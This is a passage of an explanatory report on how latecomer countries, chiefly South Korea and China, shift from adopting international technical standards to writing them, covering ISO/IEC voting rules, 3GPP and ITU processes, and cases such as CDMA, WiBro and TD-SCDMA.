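# How latecomer states move from adopting technical standards to writing them

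## What technical standards are and how a country gains a say in them

A technical standard is an agreed written specification for how a product, process or test should work. Committees of engineers write most standards, and firms follow most of them by choice. Standards cover subjects from the width of railway tracks to how laboratories should test AI systems. According to Seaman (2020), in *China and the New Geopolitics of Technical Standardization*, a study for the French institute Ifri, the United States, Germany, France and Britain had dominated the international committees over the previous four decades, with Japan and Russia some way behind.

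Most other states were standard-takers, whose firms and regulators mostly adopted standards that others had written. A standard-maker is a state whose proposals become standards that others use. Latecomers are states that entered an industry after others already held its main standards and patents. Several of them, including South Korea, China and India, have tried to become standard-makers. Some attempts succeeded, while others ended in a lost ballot or a national standard that nobody abroad adopted.

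### What a standard does and who profits from it

The shipping container is a good example of a technical standard because almost everything in a shop has travelled in one. Until the mid-1950s dockers loaded cargo piece by piece, in crates, sacks and barrels. Then Malcom McLean, an American trucking entrepreneur, put it into steel boxes that a crane could lift from a lorry onto a ship. In 1965 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) fixed the box's dimensions and strength, the stacking rules and the twist locks that hold boxes together. A crane in Rotterdam could then lift a box from any port in the world. Shipping costs fell by 25 per cent or more, according to the *World Development Report 2025* (World Bank, 2025).

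Everyone who ships goods gains from such an agreement, but the owner of the chosen technology can gain more. Some standards are impossible to follow without using a patented invention. The patent is then called a standard-essential patent, and its owner can charge every firm that follows the standard. McLean gave ISO free licences to the container patents, which helped containers to spread. The owners of mobile phone patents have charged for theirs. ISO and its sister body for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), normally accept a patented invention only if the holder offers licences worldwide on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. The parties then negotiate the price in private.

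The engineers who developed the chosen method also have a head start, since they know it long before their rivals do. According to Seaman, first movers set the standard and those who lag behind pay to adapt. Even the company McLean founded faced switching costs, because it had built its fleet around 35-foot boxes and ISO settled on lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet. Later products build on the chosen design, so the advantage can outlast the patents.

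A standard is voluntary until a contract or a law makes it binding, and trade law gives international standards a route into national law. Under Article 2.4 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force at the World Trade Organization (WTO) since 1995, a member that needs a technical regulation must base it on the relevant international standard, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate. Article 2.5 encourages members to follow international standards by presuming that a regulation that does so for a legitimate aim, such as safety, does not obstruct trade unnecessarily. Peru used these rules against the European Communities, which had reserved the name "sardines" for a single species found mainly in European waters. An international food standard allowed other species to carry the name with a qualifier, and in 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in Peru's favor.

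A country that gets its method into an international standard therefore has some influence over other countries' regulations. A companion chapter, the World Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations*, reports that poorer countries' membership of ISO jumped in 1993 in anticipation of the WTO's creation. The agreement does not list the bodies whose standards count as international. Instead, a WTO committee has settled on six principles, including openness, transparency and consensus, which leaves room for argument about whether industry consortia qualify.

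### How a text becomes an ISO or IEC standard

ISO and IEC are federations of national standards bodies, with one member per country. ISO has 130 full members. ISO and IEC run a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittees include SC 42 for artificial intelligence. Each country has one vote in SC 42. ISO, IEC and JTC 1 each had their own supplement to a shared rulebook, the Directives, until 5 October 2026, when a single text took effect (ISO, 2026). The procedure below follows that edition (ISO/IEC, 2026).

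A national body chooses its status in each committee. A P-member (participating member) must vote and contribute to meetings, while an O-member observes and may comment. A P-member that misses a required ballot receives a reminder, and it becomes an O-member if it does not give a satisfactory answer within four weeks.

| Stage | Who decides | What it takes | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New work item proposal | P-members | Two-thirds of those voting, plus experts from at least five of the countries in favour (four in committees of 16 or fewer P-members) | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair agrees |
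| Working draft | Experts in a working group | Consensus | Varies |
| Committee draft | P-members comment, the chair judges | Consensus; a two-thirds vote can settle doubt | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Enquiry draft | All national bodies | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| Final draft | All national bodies | The same as for the enquiry draft | 6 weeks |

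Abstentions and "no" votes without reasons do not count at any ballot. An enquiry draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. A project lapses if it has not reached the final ballot after 36 months, though its committee can ask for one extension of up to a year. A separate "adoption process" for ready-made documents from outside has replaced JTC 1's fast track.

The double threshold at the enquiry stage favours drafts backed by a broad coalition. Suppose 30 P-members vote 20 to 10 in favour, exactly the two-thirds required. Another 20 national bodies that are not P-members vote 17 to 3 in favour. The draft fails because 13 of the 50 votes, more than a quarter, are against it. It would have passed without the three negative votes from outside the committee.

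No state can push a text through alone, but a proposer has a lot of influence early on. It names the project leader and should bring a first draft, or at least an outline, which the experts then amend. The committee can no longer make technical changes at the final ballot. A latecomer that first reads a text at the enquiry stage is arguing over wording that others chose two years earlier.

The official posts matter for similar reasons. A national body holds the secretariat, which runs the committee's work, circulates drafts and nominates the chair. The chair has no vote but decides whether consensus exists, and may proceed despite a sustained objection after recording it. The committee appoints a convenor to lead each working group for renewable terms of up to three years. A project editor may maintain the text on the group's instructions. Everyone in these posts must set aside their national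 position. Working group experts also serve in a personal capacity, although P-members appoint most of them.

Outsiders can't easily tell how far people honour that neutrality. The World Bank found that ISO standards appear three to four months sooner, on average, when the secretariat is in a high-income country, but experience and staffing could explain this as easily as favouritism.

### Who votes at the ITU, 3GPP and the UIC

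At the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, only states can vote. Companies can join as sector members, send engineers and submit texts, and they do much of the drafting. Most telecommunications standards pass without a ballot. A study group agrees on a text, the ITU circulates it for four weeks, and it is approved if nobody raises a substantive objection. Texts with regulatory or policy consequences go through a slower process, in which at least 70 per cent of the governments that reply must agree to put the text up for approval, and a single government can then block it at the meeting. ITU standards are voluntary, except for some radio standards, which bind states once the ITU's Radio Regulations refer to them.

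Seven standards organisations from Europe, the United States, Japan, South Korea, China and India run 3GPP, the partnership that writes the specifications for mobile telephone networks. A company takes part by joining one of them. 3GPP's groups work by consensus where they can. If they vote, each member company has one vote, whatever its size, and a proposal needs 71 per cent of the votes cast. A large company can enrol several subsidiaries, each with its own vote. States are not members and governments have little direct say, so a state that wants influence in 3GPP needs firms with good engineers and the money to send them to meetings all year round.

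The voting members of the International Union of Railways (UIC) are railway companies and related organisations. Experts from the member railways draft its specifications, long known as UIC leaflets. A country's influence in the UIC therefore depends on its railway operators. ISO and IEC also write railway standards, so a government can be strong there through its national body but weak in the UIC because its operators don't take part.

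Multinational companies can influence more than one country's vote at ISO and IEC by joining several national standards bodies. The World Bank cites reports that large technology firms do this to shape AI standards, and that they hire local consultancies in countries where they have no office.

### Adapt, align, author

The World Bank's 2025 report presents a model of how a country moves from adopting standards to writing them. At a low level of development, a country adapts international standards to local conditions because its firms cannot yet meet them. As its laboratories, inspectors and firms improve, it aligns domestic rules with the international text so that factories need not make separate versions for home and export. As it grows richer, it authors standards, proposing new international ones and revising old ones to suit its own needs.

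When a country starts adapting international standards, local industry may capture the process, weaken the standards and lock the country into low quality. The World Bank therefore treats deviation from international standards as a last resort. It also says that the path from adopting standards to writing them is neither linear nor uniform across sectors. Ethiopia writes standards for teff, its local grain, while adapting others. India leads standards work on low-voltage electrification but adapts standards for fuel efficiency.

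The World Bank's model is so flexible that it is hard to refute, and it is more advice to governments than an explanation of what past latecomers did. But it makes three claims that a case could contradict. Countries should align with international standards before they help write them. Companies should supply the technical content, and the government should at most convene them. National variants, which are government-backed domestic alternatives to international standards, should be a stopgap for weak firms. China and India have instead used variants to try to gain a say in writing standards. The state also plays a much larger part in China's standards system than the World Bank recommends, so China's record is probably the hardest test of the model.

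"Authoring" also covers a wide range of activities. Under that heading, the World Bank's *World Development Report 2025 Main Messages* (2025) advises countries to attend committees, comment on drafts and bring domestic interests together. A country can do all this for years and remain a standard-taker. Participation teaches delegates how the system works and may be a precondition for influence, but it does not by itself get others to use a country's text.

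### Measuring influence

Attendance is the easiest part of participation to count. High-income countries sit on an average of 228 ISO and IEC committees and low-income countries on 20. The World Bank Group's *Who Writes the Rules?* uses this gap to divide "takers" from "shapers". The figures come from a survey of 116 national standards bodies, in which the medians are 70 and 3. A few very active countries raise the high-income average, and the typical high-income country is absent from most committees. Companies supply 57 per cent of delegates from high-income countries and 20 per cent of those from low-income countries, where staff of the national standards body fill about half the seats.

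Governments like to quote how many secretariats and convenorships they hold. According to *China's Evolution in International Standardization*, slides by the economics consultancy Compass Lexecon, China went from 51 ISO secretariats in 2012 to 76 in 2022, and from 75 convenors in 2012 to 226 in 2021. Secretariats rose by half while convenorships trebled, so the size of China's gain depends on which measure is used. ISO today has 779 technical committees and subcommittees and 2,556 working groups. China's posts come to roughly a tenth of those totals, a large share for one country but well short of control. A count of posts also doesn't distinguish a busy group on wireless security from a dormant one on screw threads.

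A count of proposed new work items shows initiative, but it includes items that later lapse or that the working group changes beyond recognition. Published standards are a better basis for a count, though a country's part in them can be unclear. Compass Lexecon credits China with having "contributed to the formulation of" 182 international standards by 2015, and a contribution can be anything from a single comment to a whole text.

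For 3GPP, analysts count the technical contributions that working groups accept. This count is closer to the substance of the standards, but it gives a correction to a table the same weight as a new coding method. Several firms may also sign the same contribution, and a company can split one idea across many contributions.

The money in standards comes from essential patents, those that anyone implementing a standard has to use. *Encourage FRAND SEP licensing negotiations through patent pools, intermediaries*, an article in the trade publication ip fray, reports that China now owns the largest share of these patents in key technologies. It also reports that Chinese holders, led by Huawei, have the most patent families for Wi-Fi 7, a recent version of the wireless standard. Such rankings usually start from owners' own declarations of which patents are essential. Owners have reason to declare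 too many, and a court may later find that a declared patent is not essential. A large portfolio of marginal patents can also earn less than a small portfolio of good ones.

The use of a country's standards abroad best fits the definition of a standard-maker, but it is also the hardest to measure. A national body may formally adopt a standard that no factory follows. A buyer may accept a foreign standard because it came with a loan or a construction contract. Some of the most widely used specifications did not go through an international committee at first. The World Bank gives Microsoft Windows and Adobe's PDF as examples of de facto standards, which prevail through market use without a vote.

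These measures can give very different results for the same country. Suppose a country holds 60 ISO convenorships, in ceramics, packaging and tourism, and has steered 25 proposals to publication. By posts and proposals it is a rising power. It also exports 50 million phones a year at $200 each. If it pays 4 per cent of the price in royalties to foreign patent holders, that comes to $400 million a year, while its own essential patents bring in $15 million. It is still a standard-taker in its most important export industry. A neighbour with three convenorships and one very good radio laboratory could be weak by posts and proposals but strong in patents.

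An official count of posts or proposals is therefore best read as its publisher's claim and compared with independent evidence of how the ballots went, who pays whom for licences, and whether anyone abroad uses the standard by choice.

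## South Korea: from export inspection to mobile phone standards

In the early 1960s South Korea set out to grow by exporting, and its factories had to learn to meet foreign buyers' specifications. The government passed a Metrology Act and an Industrial Standardization Act in 1961 and an Export Inspection Act in 1962. That year it also issued its first 43 Korean Industrial Standards (KS), for textiles, soap and other goods, and in 1963 the country joined ISO and IEC. Complaints from abroad grew along with exports, so in 1964 the government named 15 private agencies to inspect goods before shipment. Some of them grew into today's testing institutes, according to Lee and Kim's *From Standards Adopter to Standards Author*, a background paper for the World Bank's 2025 report.

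The government introduced a quality label, the KS Mark, in 1963. A factory could put it on a product once inspectors had approved its equipment, tests and quality control. Public bodies favoured marked goods in their purchasing, and one veteran of the system told Lee and Kim that this preference was critical in getting firms to adopt KS. Every cinema in the country showed a short film on industrial standardization before the main feature. From 1977 manufacturers could not sell certain products, such as electric wire and pressure vessels, without the mark.

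Much of the content of South Korea's standards came from abroad. The country had about 6,700 national standards by the end of the 1970s, partly because it had adopted Japanese ones. Foreign loans also helped pay for accurate measurement. The Korea Standards Research Institute, founded in 1975, used $5 million from the American aid agency USAID and $8 million from the Asian Development Bank. The institute's first head lobbied for a clause on standards in the constitution, which since 1980 has obliged the state to establish a national standards system.

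The Framework Act on National Standards of 1999 required the government to draw up national plans for standards, and a new Korean Agency for Technology and Standards (KATS) took over the work. One early task was to bring Korean standards into line with ISO and IEC texts, as the WTO's 1995 agreement encouraged. Of the Korean standards that had an international counterpart, 63 per cent matched it in 2001, word for word or with modifications, and 99 per cent did in 2003. The number of Korean standards doubled to 23,923 between 2001 and 2011, largely because KATS adopted international texts.

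Korea began funding the writing of standards in the same decade. Officials drafting the plan for 2006–2010 worried that heavy research spending had produced few standards. Ministries then required research programmes to study trends in standards at the planning stage, and told evaluators to give credit for standards work. In 2007 the government added the National Standardization Capacity Enhancement Program, which awards annual competitive grants to teams that turn research into standards. Its budget rose from 17.9 billion won (about $19 million) in 2007 to 43.3 billion won ($33 million) in 2023.

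### The official counts

Lee and Kim rely on two KATS series to show that Korea has become an author of standards. One counts new work item proposals to ISO and IEC, and the other counts Korean-held posts in the two organisations and their joint committees.

| Year | Proposals that year | Proposals to date | Chairs | Secretariats | Convenors | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | not given | not given | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
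| 2002 | not given | 24 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 18 |
| 2006 | 45 | 125 | 13 | 15 | 25 | 53 |
| 2012 | 58 | 508 | 15 | 21 | 86 | 122 |
| 2018 | 81 | 916 | 18 | 29 | 160 | 207 |
| 2024 | 93 | 1,409 | 26 | 31 | 220 | 277 |

The yearly figures are more informative than the running total, which can only rise. Korean proposals rose from 9 in 2003 to 78 in 2009, then stayed between 52 and 85 a year until 2024. Most of the increase in annual activity therefore came before 2010, although the running total has more than quadrupled since 2009. Convenorships account for four-fifths of the growth in posts.

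KATS runs the system that these figures measure, so it has an interest in good numbers. It also publishes results for the grant programme, which better show what became of the proposals. From 2008 to 2015 the programme's teams proposed 439 international standards, and international bodies newly adopted 210. From 2017 to 2023 the figures were 366 and 290. The rise in adoptions from 48 to 79 per cent of proposals may simply reflect a change in how KATS counts, because the 2016 figures are missing and annual adoptions jump from 27 before the gap to 46 after it.

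Korea submitted 9,296 contributions to the ITU between 2005 and 2024, or 9.2 per cent of the total. That put it third, behind China (17.1 per cent) and the United States (9.6 per cent). The count comes from the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), the Korean body that represents the country in 3GPP.

### CDMA: licensed technology, first to market

Korea's record in telecommunications allows a better test, because several of its projects have already succeeded or failed commercially. The earliest used foreign technology. Demand for mobile phones surged after the 1988 Seoul Olympics and overloaded the analogue network. In 1989 the government started a project to build a digital one, which the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state laboratory, had proposed. In 1991 ETRI agreed to develop code division multiple access (CDMA) with the American company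 Qualcomm. CDMA lets many phones share the same frequencies by giving each call its own code, and no operator had yet used it commercially. The government made it the national standard for digital mobile phones in 1994, according to the timeline in Kim's (2026) slides, *From Standards Adopter to Standards Author*. SK Telecom built the world's first commercial CDMA network, which opened in 1996 and closed in 2020, according to Inquirer's *S. Korea to end 2G network services by June*.

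The project gave Qualcomm a national market for its untried system and gave Korean manufacturers early experience of making CDMA equipment. By 2009 Samsung and LG were two of the world's largest phone makers (Elmer-DeWitt, 2009, *The iPhone is headed to Seoul*), though CDMA was only one reason for their rise. They also had to pay Qualcomm large royalties (The Korea Times, 2011, *WiBro services available nationwide*). Korea benefited from adopting the standard early, although it did not write it.

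### WIPI: a compulsory platform and a trade dispute

The Wireless Internet Platform for Interoperability (WIPI) was a Korean software layer through which phone users could download games and other programs. The government planned to make it the only such platform in the country. That would have shut out Qualcomm's BREW, which already had more than seven million Korean subscribers. Sun Microsystems, another American company, had also complained to the US Trade Representative (USTR). Sun withdrew its complaint in May 2003, when the Korean standards forum agreed to use its mobile version of the Java programming language (Toh 2003, *Sun Selected for Korean Next-Gen Wireless Internet Platform*).

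Qualcomm was still excluded. In December 2003 the US Trade Representative, Robert Zoellick, wrote to Korea's trade minister to complain, and within weeks Seoul gave up on an exclusive standard. According to RCR Wireless' *Korea backs off WIPI standard*, the United States argued that a standard breaks WTO rules if it is not technologically neutral and helps only the country that created it. A legal analysis, *Bilateral Disputes Over Broadband Standards, Interoperability, and WTO Rules*, concludes that the rules limit governments less than American companies asserted and leave room to promote interoperability. The two sides settled in April 2004. According to Converge Digest, Korea could require operators to use WIPI, and operators could add Qualcomm's BREW. Zoellick's office announced the deal in the same week that China shelved WAPI, its own wireless security standard.

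*The political economy of standards setting by newcomers* argues that WIPI was ratified and WAPI failed partly because the Korean process was more open and Seoul was willing to compromise. But ratification is weak evidence of success. WIPI became compulsory in 2005, yet in June 2007 Qualcomm and the operator KTF announced phones on which WIPI depended on BREW, the foreign product it would have excluded (Qualcomm, 2007).

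The rule also kept foreign phones out, since few manufacturers wanted to adapt a handset for one country. Korean companies made almost 90 per cent of the phones sold in South Korea, according to Campaign Asia's *Korea set to open door to foreign mobile manufacturers*. The Korea Communications Commission, the regulator, abolished the requirement from 1 April 2009 and said it wanted more choice and lower prices. The Korea Times (2008) attributed the change to American trade pressure, which is compatible with the regulator's explanation. Apple's iPhone went on sale in South Korea in November 2009.

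### Mobile television that outlived its audience

Meanwhile, the government tried a different approach with IT839, its 2004 information technology strategy, which backed services including mobile television and mobile broadband. For both, Korean engineers developed technology within an existing foreign family of standards and sought international approval while they were still building the system.

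Terrestrial digital multimedia broadcasting (T-DMB) sends television to phones and car receivers. It extends DAB, a European standard for digital radio. South Korea began developing it in 2002, partly to reduce reliance on foreign technology. The World DAB Forum's technical committee adopted T-DMB in December 2004, and the European telecommunications standards body ETSI followed in 2005, the year broadcasts started around Seoul. The ITU recommended it in 2007. No trade dispute like those with the United States arose, and the foreign bodies accepted a proposal that fitted their existing standards.

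T-DMB once had up to 20 million users in South Korea, but smartphones and streaming services replaced it and usage fell to about 2 per cent, according to Asia Business Daily's *Annual Cost in Billions, Usage Rate Only 2%*. The government still designates it, with FM radio, as a compulsory channel for disaster warnings in tunnels and underground spaces. A survey found poor reception in about 3,400 of the country's 4,960 tunnels, yet the regulator hasn't refused any operator a renewal in the past decade. Kim's slides credit T-DMB with establishing Korean leadership in mobile broadcasting, but their timeline ends with the ITU's approval and lists no launch abroad.

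### WiBro: an international standard that operators abandoned

The government had reserved radio frequencies around 2.3 GHz for rural telephone connections, which few people wanted. At the end of 2002 it decided to use the frequencies for a portable internet service, later named WiBro (wireless broadband). ETRI and Samsung led the development from January 2003, with KT, SK Telecom and two other operators taking part. ETRI says it wrote the specification and built the system at the same time, so that a working prototype could support the case for standardisation. In December 2004 engineers showed live video on a bus travelling at 20 kilometres an hour.

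The United States objected again in its 2004 report on trade barriers, which criticised the plan to allow only one standard in the 2.3 GHz band, as RCR Wireless reported. Korea's ministry responded by endorsing 802.16, a family of wireless specifications from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US-based professional body. Korea gave up a separate national standard, but its engineers helped write the shared one by working to get WiBro's functions into the mobile version, 802.16e. By 2005 the Korean and IEEE texts were the same. Companies elsewhere sold the technology as mobile WiMAX.

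KT and SK Telecom opened the service in June 2006, and in October 2007 the ITU accepted the technology as its sixth standard for third-generation (3G) mobile networks. China reportedly opposed it as a rival to its own 3G standard. ETRI's account and Kim's both end with the ITU's decision. The two operators had 104,261 subscribers at the end of 2007 and 454,994 at the end of 2010, according to *Current Status and Prospect of WiBro Market* (Seok, Lee and Song, 2011), which ETRI itself published. The 2010 figure was about 1 per cent of the country's mobile phone users.

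WiBro looked stronger abroad. Seok and colleagues counted 195 operators in 90 countries that were offering the service or preparing to in early 2011, many of them in poorer countries with weak fixed networks. But they call all mobile WiMAX "WiBro", which exaggerates Korea's share in a standard that it wrote with others. The larger operators were also beginning to abandon the technology. Yota in Russia, which used Samsung's equipment, announced in May 2010 that it would stop building WiBro networks and switch to Long Term Evolution (LTE), the fourth-generation technology that 3GPP had specified. Clearwire in the United States was also testing LTE.

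LTE had an advantage over WiBro because it was an upgrade of the 3G networks that most operators already owned. The Korea Times (2011) listed Verizon, AT&T, Vodafone and NTT Docomo among the companies that had chosen it. The two technologies were about 90 per cent alike at their core, by the newspaper's estimate, so WiBro's technical merits could not make up for its smaller scale. China's backing for a version of LTE suited to the type of frequencies WiBro used gave WiBro operators an easy way to switch. Seok and colleagues saw these risks, yet quoted a forecast of 62 million subscribers worldwide by 2015.

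Feigenbaum, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in the Carnegie Endowment collection *Korea's Path to Digital Leadership*, attribute WiBro's weakness in South Korea to incomplete coverage, the small number of devices and a lack of online services that needed its speed. The Korea Times (2011) reported in November that KT would stop investing in WiBro and spend $1.1 billion on LTE the following year. In April 2012 the regulator nevertheless ordered KT and SK Telecom to keep the service running. An SK Telecom representative told Cho (2012), in *WiBro*, that it "does not really yield revenue".

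### Working inside 3GPP

Korean manufacturers already took part in 3GPP before WiBro's defeat made it even more important to them. According to Feigenbaum and colleagues, Korea often used national standards to protect its home market, but its companies now try to shape international standards and be among the first to sell products that follow them.

In 2020, the consultancy Strategy Analytics ranked companies by their contributions to 3GPP's fifth-generation (5G) standards, placing China's Huawei first, Samsung sixth and LG eleventh. In 2021, the German patent analysis firm IPlytics ranked Samsung second and LG third for 5G patents, again behind Huawei. The difference may mean that Korean firms are better at patenting than at getting texts accepted into standards, though patent rankings depend heavily on what owners declare.

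South Koreans then took leadership posts in 3GPP. Younsun Kim, a Samsung engineer, chaired the physical layer working group, which specifies how phones and base stations turn data into radio signals. The group accounts for more than 60 per cent of the patents in 3GPP's standards, according to Asia Business Daily's *Reelection of Kim Yoon-sun as Chair of 3GPP RAN1 Master*. In March 2025, at a meeting in Incheon, Younsun Kim became chair of the whole radio access network group for a term ending in March 2027. Raeyoung Kim of LG became a vice-chair of the group for services and system design. They were the first Koreans to lead at that level, according to the science ministry's announcement in Asia Business Daily's *Korea Produces First Chairperson for 3GPP Technical Plenary*.

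The radio group's chair matters because 3GPP began studying sixth-generation (6G) technology during this term. The election is weaker evidence of influence than the announcement implies, because 3GPP's *RAN#107 Elections* (2025) lists Younsun Kim as the only candidate. Rival companies may have widely supported Kim, or nobody else may have wanted the job. A company's posts are also a poor measure of its home country's. Samsung counted three chairs and five vice-chairs in 3GPP later in 2025, and one of those vice-chairs works at its laboratory in Beijing.

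### How well "author" fits

In mobile telephony, South Korea can fairly be described as a writer of standards. Samsung and LG contribute to specifications that operators use worldwide, and outside analysts rank both companies highly. However, the two companies do the writing, and state laboratories and the TTA support them.

The case for Korea as a writer of standards is weaker at ISO and IEC. Only 24 of the 263 Koreans who held leadership posts there in 2023 came from industry, and many of the rest worked at universities and research institutes. Company engineers told Lee and Kim that their employers gave them little support or reward for standards work. Academics can write good standards, but companies have more reason to put them into products. Korea also adopts far more standards than it proposes. In 2011, 15,365 of its 23,923 national standards corresponded to ISO or IEC texts, while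 it had made 450 proposals in its history. Most countries that write standards probably still adopt other countries' standards in most fields, and Korea's claim to be a standards writer rests on a few industries.

Korea's history only partly supports the World Bank's model, in which countries adapt, align and then author. Lee and Kim wrote for the same World Bank project, so their agreement with the model is not independent confirmation. Korea did build up testing and quality control for decades before it proposed many standards. But its proposals grew from 9 in 2003 to 61 in 2007, while KATS was still adopting thousands of international texts. The government also went well beyond convening companies by choosing technologies, paying for research and telling operators what to run. That worked for CDMA, probably because operators in other countries later bought the same kind of equipment. Similar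 compulsion over WIPI led to a trade dispute and kept foreign phones out, and over WiBro it kept a service running that its operators wanted to leave.

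## China's mobile standards from 3G to 6G

China joined the IEC in 1957 and ISO in 1978. Its engineers wrote the first national standards by translating Soviet ones, then turned to international standards after the economic reforms of 1978. By 2001 China had 19,744 national standards, 8,621 of which adopted international ones, according to a Compass Lexecon background paper for the World Bank's 2025 report.

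Government bodies run China's standards system. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC), founded in 2001, sets strategy, approves projects and represents the country in ISO and IEC. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology represents it in the ITU, according to *China's rise as a standards power*, a study by the Dutch foreign policy institute Clingendael. International influence has been an official goal since at least 2006, when a national science plan urged the country to "strive to make our country's technology standards international standards". An outline published in 2021 sets targets for 2035 and names artificial intelligence among the priority fields.

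China passed its first Standardization Law in 1988 and revised it in 2017. The revised law, in force since 2018, recognises five kinds of standard. Government bodies issue national, industry and local standards. Industry associations and alliances write association standards, and companies write enterprise standards for their own use. Most standards are voluntary, but a minority of national standards are legally binding. An EU manufacturer can usually meet a safety law without following the matching European standard, whereas a Chinese manufacturer must follow a mandatory standard exactly.

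The reform cut the number of mandatory national standards by about 41 per cent, to 2,111 in 2019. Excluding enterprise standards, association standards rose from 6 per cent of the total in 2018 to 28 per cent in 2023. Compass Lexecon sees this as a partial convergence with the industry-led Western model. That fairly describes who writes standards inside China, but it is less clear that the state has loosened its control over what goes abroad, since SAC and the ministry still hold China's seats in ISO, IEC and the ITU.

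### The official counts

Chinese officials publish running totals of the country's work in ISO and IEC. The figures below come from two state media reports, *2025年我国标准国际化工作成效显著* (李, 2026) and *2026年1月至9月我国牵头制定国际标准220项* (李, 2026). The first row is the total minus the later periods.

| Period | Proposals to ISO and IEC | Published standards that China led |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2020 | 2,021 | 965 |
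| 2021–2025 | 1,740 | 1,183 |
| January–September 2026 | 318 | 220 |
| Total | 4,079 | 2,368 |

China made 505 proposals in 2025, 16 per cent more than in 2024, when it made about 436, nearly five times South Korea's 93. More than half of the standards China has led date from 2021 or later, so its output is still growing, while South Korea's rate of proposals changed little between 2009 and 2023. A standard counts as led by China if Chinese experts headed the project, however much of the final wording they wrote.

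The numbers also change meaning as people repeat them. Compass Lexecon's paper gives 1,337 as the number of proposals China had made to ISO and IEC by the end of 2022. Its slides use 1,337 for proposals on one page and for international standards "led by Chinese experts" on another. The official series implies about 2,000 proposals by the end of 2020, so 1,337 is more likely to be the number of standards. Counts of the experts involved also vary. 环球网, a state-run news site, reported in May 2025 that more than 14,000 Chinese experts had registered for international standards work. Two months later, *China deepens standards cooperation* (Cheng 2025) put the number involved in ISO at about 5,000. The 14,000 figure is a cumulative count of registrations, and the 5,000 figure is probably closer to the number who take part.

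Chinese nationals have also held the top posts. Zhang Xiaogang was president of ISO from 2015 to 2017, and Zhao Houlin was elected head of the ITU in 2014 and again in 2018. Neither job involves writing standards, so the working posts give a better idea of China's position. From 2001 to 2004, China had one vice-chair and three rapporteurs (experts who lead work on a single question) in the ITU's standards arm. From 2017 to 2020, it had 25 chairs and vice-chairs and 89 rapporteurs. For 2025 to 2028, Compass Lexecon reports "100% election success" because all 11 Chinese nominees won posts as chairs or vice-chairs. Unless the two counts cover different posts, that is fewer than China held from 2017 to 2020.

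Two official figures come closer to measuring use. China's state broadcaster reported that by October 2026, 347 Chinese standards had become national standards or technical documents in other countries, and overseas construction and investment projects had applied more than 3,300. Chinese contractors may have brought their own standards to these projects, so the larger number is weak evidence that foreign buyers wanted Chinese standards.

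### TD-SCDMA: a place among the 3G standards

China was still a newcomer to the mobile industry when it began its most ambitious attempt to write a standard. It had adopted GSM, the European second-generation (2G) system, in 1993. According to Marukawa's *Diminishing Returns to High-Tech Standards Wars* (2014), companies that had not helped develop GSM paid its patent holders between 6 and 10 per cent of the price of each handset. Employees of Chinese manufacturers told Marukawa that a tacit agreement spared their companies these fees as long as they did not export. China therefore had good reason to want its own patents if it hoped to export phones.

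In April 1997 the ITU asked for proposals for the third generation (3G). China at first only set up a team to evaluate others' proposals. The work taught its engineers the process, and that October some of them became the first Chinese representatives to attend a meeting of the European standards body ETSI. In 1998 two ministries invited Chinese proposals and chose a design called TD-SCDMA, which grew out of a wireless system from a joint venture between the state-run China Academy of Telecommunications Technology and Cwill, a company founded by two Chinese engineers working in the United States. The academy submitted the proposal on 29 June 1998, the last day allowed, with the signatures of the minister and two vice-ministers. Whalley, Zhou and An (2009), in *Chinese Experience with Global 3G Standard-Setting*, trace these steps in detail. Datang, the state company that later developed the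 technology, separated from the academy in 1998.

TD stands for "time division". Most mobile systems reserve one band of frequencies for signals from the phone and another for signals to it. A time-division system uses a single band and switches direction many times a second, so an operator doesn't need a matching pair of bands and can give more of the time to downloads if customers want that.

The German company Siemens had backed a time-division design of its own in Europe, which lost to W-CDMA, the system that Nokia, Ericsson and Japan's NTT DoCoMo supported. Siemens then switched to the Chinese proposal and signed a development agreement with Datang in July 1998. At one point it had more than 500 researchers in China. Kshetri, Palvia and Dai (2011), in *Chinese institutions and standardization*, put Siemens's spending on the project at $1 billion by early 2001, while Whalley and colleagues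 report $70 million between 1998 and 2003. The smaller figure has a clearer origin, since a Siemens manager gave it at a press conference.

The ITU received 16 proposals and hoped to merge them into one standard, or at most two. The European-Japanese and American camps would not compromise, so in November 1999 the ITU accepted five. One was an upgrade of GSM and another was mainly for cordless phones at home. The three real 3G standards were W-CDMA, the American CDMA2000 and China's TD-SCDMA, which the ITU confirmed in May 2000. In March 2001 3GPP added TD-SCDMA to its specifications. China therefore won recognition without having to defeat a rival, and it would probably have lost if the ITU had insisted on a single standard. Whalley and colleagues also credit TD-SCDMA's recognition to support from Siemens, which WAPI, China's wireless security standard, lacked.

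### Eight years without a licence

The ITU's approval did not produce a working network. W-CDMA and CDMA2000 had been in development for about ten years when China submitted its proposal, and Huawei and ZTE, later the country's largest equipment makers, had little experience with wireless equipment. Datang was short of money, and its mobile subsidiary had a research team of 130 in the first half of 2003. That year, Siemens and Datang fell out over a change to the signal format. Siemens then started a joint venture with Huawei. Gao (2014), in *A latecomer's strategy to promote a technology standard*, concludes that new technology was far from enough for Datang, which also had to win over officials and scholars.

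The Chinese government protected TD-SCDMA with spectrum and subsidies. In October 2002 it reserved 155 MHz for TD-SCDMA and between 120 and 180 MHz, depending on the account, for its two rivals together. It also set up a fund of 700 million yuan, roughly $90 million, for an alliance of Chinese manufacturers, which passed the money to Datang as licence fees, so part of the patent income from China's own standard was a public subsidy. The foreign contribution to the design also makes it doubtful that TD-SCDMA could have achieved one of its stated aims, freeing China from foreign patents.

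The ministry's most costly measure was refusing to license any 3G service until TD-SCDMA was ready. China issued its 3G licences in January 2009, more than seven years after NTT DoCoMo opened the first W-CDMA network in October 2001. The ministry gave W-CDMA to China Unicom and CDMA2000 to China Telecom. China Mobile, by far the largest operator, had to use TD-SCDMA, although it preferred W-CDMA because that shared a core network with its existing GSM system.

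Marukawa collected the operators' subscriber numbers, in millions:

| End of year | China Mobile (TD-SCDMA) | China Unicom (W-CDMA) | China Telecom (CDMA2000) | China Mobile's share of 3G |
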